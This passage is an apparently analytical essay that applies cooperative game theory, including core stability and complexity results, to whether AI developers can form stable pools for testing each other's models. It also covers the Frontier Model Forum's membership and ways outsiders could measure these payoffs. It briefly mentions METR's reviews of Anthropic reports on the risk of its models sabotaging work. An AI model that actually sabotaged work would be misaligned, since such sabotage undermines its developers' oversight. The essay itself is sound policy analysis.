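Outside audits do not require a coalition. If each company hires its own auditor and its payoff depends only on its own audit, a group can achieve nothing that its members could not achieve separately. The core then contains exactly one outcome, in which every company gets the best payoff it could get alone. Even if all six signatories kept to an accord on such audits for years, that would not show whether they could form a stable testing pool.

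The signatories' payoffs may depend on each other more than this. A company might accept a slow, thorough audit only if its rivals did the same, or an auditor who worked for several companies might apply lessons from one to the next. In either case the companies could gain from acting together, which would make the accord a more interesting test of cooperation.

### Two developers and three

The 2025 exercise provides little evidence about larger pools because it had only two members. In a two-developer game, only a developer acting alone or both acting together can block an arrangement. An arrangement is therefore in the core if it gives each developer at least its solo payoff and no alternative would be better for both.

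Such an arrangement always exists under the earlier conditions on V(S), as long as the pair can do whatever its members could do separately, so the core is never empty with two developers. For example, the lopsided test that gives developers 1 and 2 payoffs of 3 and 2 is stable if there is no developer 3 to offer either of them a better coalition.

The 2025 exercise may not have been in the core even of a two-developer game, because both companies might have gained more from testing unreleased models or lending each other red-teamers. But they may also have judged that these options would expose too much. Treating them as the only two players is also a simplification, because each could have approached Google instead.

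Once Google is a player, there are three intermediate coalitions, meaning those with more than one company but not all of them: OpenAI with Anthropic, OpenAI with Google, and Anthropic with Google. A stable pool has to give at least one company in each pair as much as it would get from the pair's own best plan. With four developers there are 10 intermediate coalitions, and with six there are 56.

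OpenAI and Anthropic have some idea of what they could achieve as a pair because they have already tried it. No similar exercise between Google and either company appears to have been published. If the three companies could run tests in pairs while remaining in the standards body, these tests would give them no reason to leave.

### How hard is it to find the core?

Even if someone had measured every payoff, finding out whether a stable arrangement exists could take impractically long when there are many players.

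In *Complexity of Determining Nonemptiness of the Core*, Conitzer and Sandholm describe a game compactly by listing payoffs only for coalitions that achieve something new together. All other options come from combining separate coalitions. They prove that deciding whether the core of a game described this way is non-empty is NP-complete, with or without transferable utility. NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose solutions are easy to check, and no known method solves all of them quickly.

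The proof for games without payments includes three players much like the lopsided developers. Any two can form a pair with payoffs of 2 and 1, and each player gets 2 with one partner and 1 with the other, in a cycle, so no arrangement among the three alone is stable. They can escape the cycle by joining a fourth player, w, in a group that gives everyone 3. But w can get 4 by pairing with any ordinary player who has been left with nothing.

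Certain groups of three ordinary players give each member a payoff of 2. If all the ordinary players can split into such groups, nobody is left over to tempt w, and the whole arrangement is stable. Otherwise w leaves and the cycle resumes. Deciding whether such a split exists is NP-complete, so deciding whether the core is non-empty is at least as hard.

The hard part is working out what the grand coalition can do. Given a complete list of its options, a computer can simply compare each one with what the smaller coalitions offer. However, Conitzer and Sandholm show that the problem remains NP-complete if members can pay one another only inside the grand coalition, even when its total payoff is known. This is the earlier case in which a competition authority approves payments only for an industry-wide pool.

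The pool must then find a feasible plan that matches the outside payoff of at least one member in every group that might leave. With the lopsided tests, the unequal plan (2, 3, 1) does this by satisfying only developers 1 and 2. When many groups overlap, there may be far too many combinations of members to try.

Finding a stable outcome can be hard even when one certainly exists. Kintali, Poplawski and colleagues (2009), in *Reducibility Among Fractional Stability Problems*, prove that finding a core point of a balanced game is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. Problems in this class always have a solution, but finding it can be like following an enormous chain to its end while seeing only one link at a time. Scarf's procedure always reaches a core point, but its running time grows exponentially in the worst case.

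Checking a proposed plan can be hard too. In the common-budget model, Martínez Mori and Toriello prove that deciding whether a plan is in the core is co-NP-complete. One blocking coalition is enough to prove a plan unstable, but there may be no comparably short proof that no such coalition exists.

These results describe how the work grows with the number of players. They matter little for six leading AI developers, which can form only 63 coalitions. Even if each coalition had a thousand possible plans, comparing every plan for the full pool with every alternative would take 63 million comparisons, which an ordinary computer can do quickly. In the common-budget model, checking a plan means solving at most 63 routine linear programmes. Checking would be much harder for the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose founders, about 35 in all, could form more than 34 billion coalitions.

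### The missing payoffs

The main obstacle is that nobody has measured the payoffs. With six developers, each belongs to 32 of the 63 possible coalitions, so a full description of the game would need 192 payoffs even if every coalition had only one plan. If there are spillovers, a developer's payoff also depends on how the others group themselves. Six developers can divide into separate groups in 203 ways, which raises the number of payoffs to 1,218.

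Rankings would be enough to determine the NTU core. But no AI developer appears to have published a ranking of possible testing partners, and a company may not know its own ranking before it has worked with them.

The number of flaws a partner finds would be a poor measure of how much a developer benefits from shared testing. One route to catastrophic misuse matters more than a hundred minor failures, and a thorough test that finds nothing can still provide assurance. The count would also have to exclude flaws the developer would have found by itself. In 2025, for example, OpenAI said that some of Anthropic's results agreed with its own earlier findings.

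Companies could better measure what a partner's testing adds if each recorded its known flaws and planned tests before the partner began. An independent reviewer could then compare the partner's findings with this record and judge how serious the new ones were. The comparison would not account for staff time or the harm from exposure, and it would cover only pairs that had worked together.

### What outsiders could look for

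Without direct measurements, researchers could learn something from how companies behave, most obviously from exits. If several members left a pool together, set up their own and kept it going, they would probably all prefer the new arrangement. A single departure is harder to interpret, because the company might expect to free-ride on the remaining members' findings.

Outsiders may not know whether a company has left a coalition. In June 2026, Meserole listed six members of the Frontier Model Forum, but in August the Forum's home page named only Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other two, Amazon and Meta, may still have been members, since a home page need not name every member.

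A breakaway pool would be stronger evidence if its members gave up something in the old pool to join it. It is unclear whether the planned standards body meets this test. Its three founders are also Forum members, but they may want a smaller group to do a different job. The Open Secure AI Alliance does not appear to be a breakaway from the Forum, because none of its named founders was among the Forum's six members.

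Refusals of access could help identify which pairs of developers are unlikely to work together. Researchers would need to know what access a developer refused, whom it refused, and whether it granted the same access to anyone else. A developer that rejects one rival but accepts another reveals part of its ranking of potential partners. Hugging Face's experience is weaker evidence, because the safeguards that blocked its work did not reflect a decision to refuse that particular company.

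Redactions provide some information about how much a developer expects exposure to harm it. METR (2025) reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models, and judged that the redactions in the public version were justified on balance. METR (2026) reviewed a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6, and received five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public, so Anthropic was evidently more willing to show them to an independent evaluator than to publish them. To estimate the harm from sharing information in a pool of rivals, researchers would also need to know which passages Anthropic would have shown to OpenAI or Google.

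Companies' stated reasons for joining are easier to collect but less reliable. *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* (Zeff, 2025) reports that the 2025 exercise aimed to uncover blind spots in each company's internal tests and to demonstrate how leading developers could work together. The first aim concerns assurance, but a company could achieve the second, and improve its reputation, even if it learned nothing from the tests. Knowing which other offers a company had turned down would be more useful.

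A neutral organisation could also ask the companies in confidence which groups they would prefer to join. If there were no spillovers and each group had only one plan, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would each need to rank four options: the full pool, a pair with either of the others, and testing alone. Those rankings would be enough to check by hand whether the full pool is stable. The companies might not answer honestly, because one that pretended to prefer a pair might get better terms for staying in the full pool.

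A list of members does not show whether a coalition is stable. The three lopsided developers could all be in the full pool when g is 2.2, where the pool is stable, or when g is 1.9, where every pair would gain by leaving but may not have done so yet. At 2.2, they could also all be testing alone, even though the core is non-empty. To tell these cases apart, an observer would have to know whether the weaker partner in each pair would accept an offer to leave.
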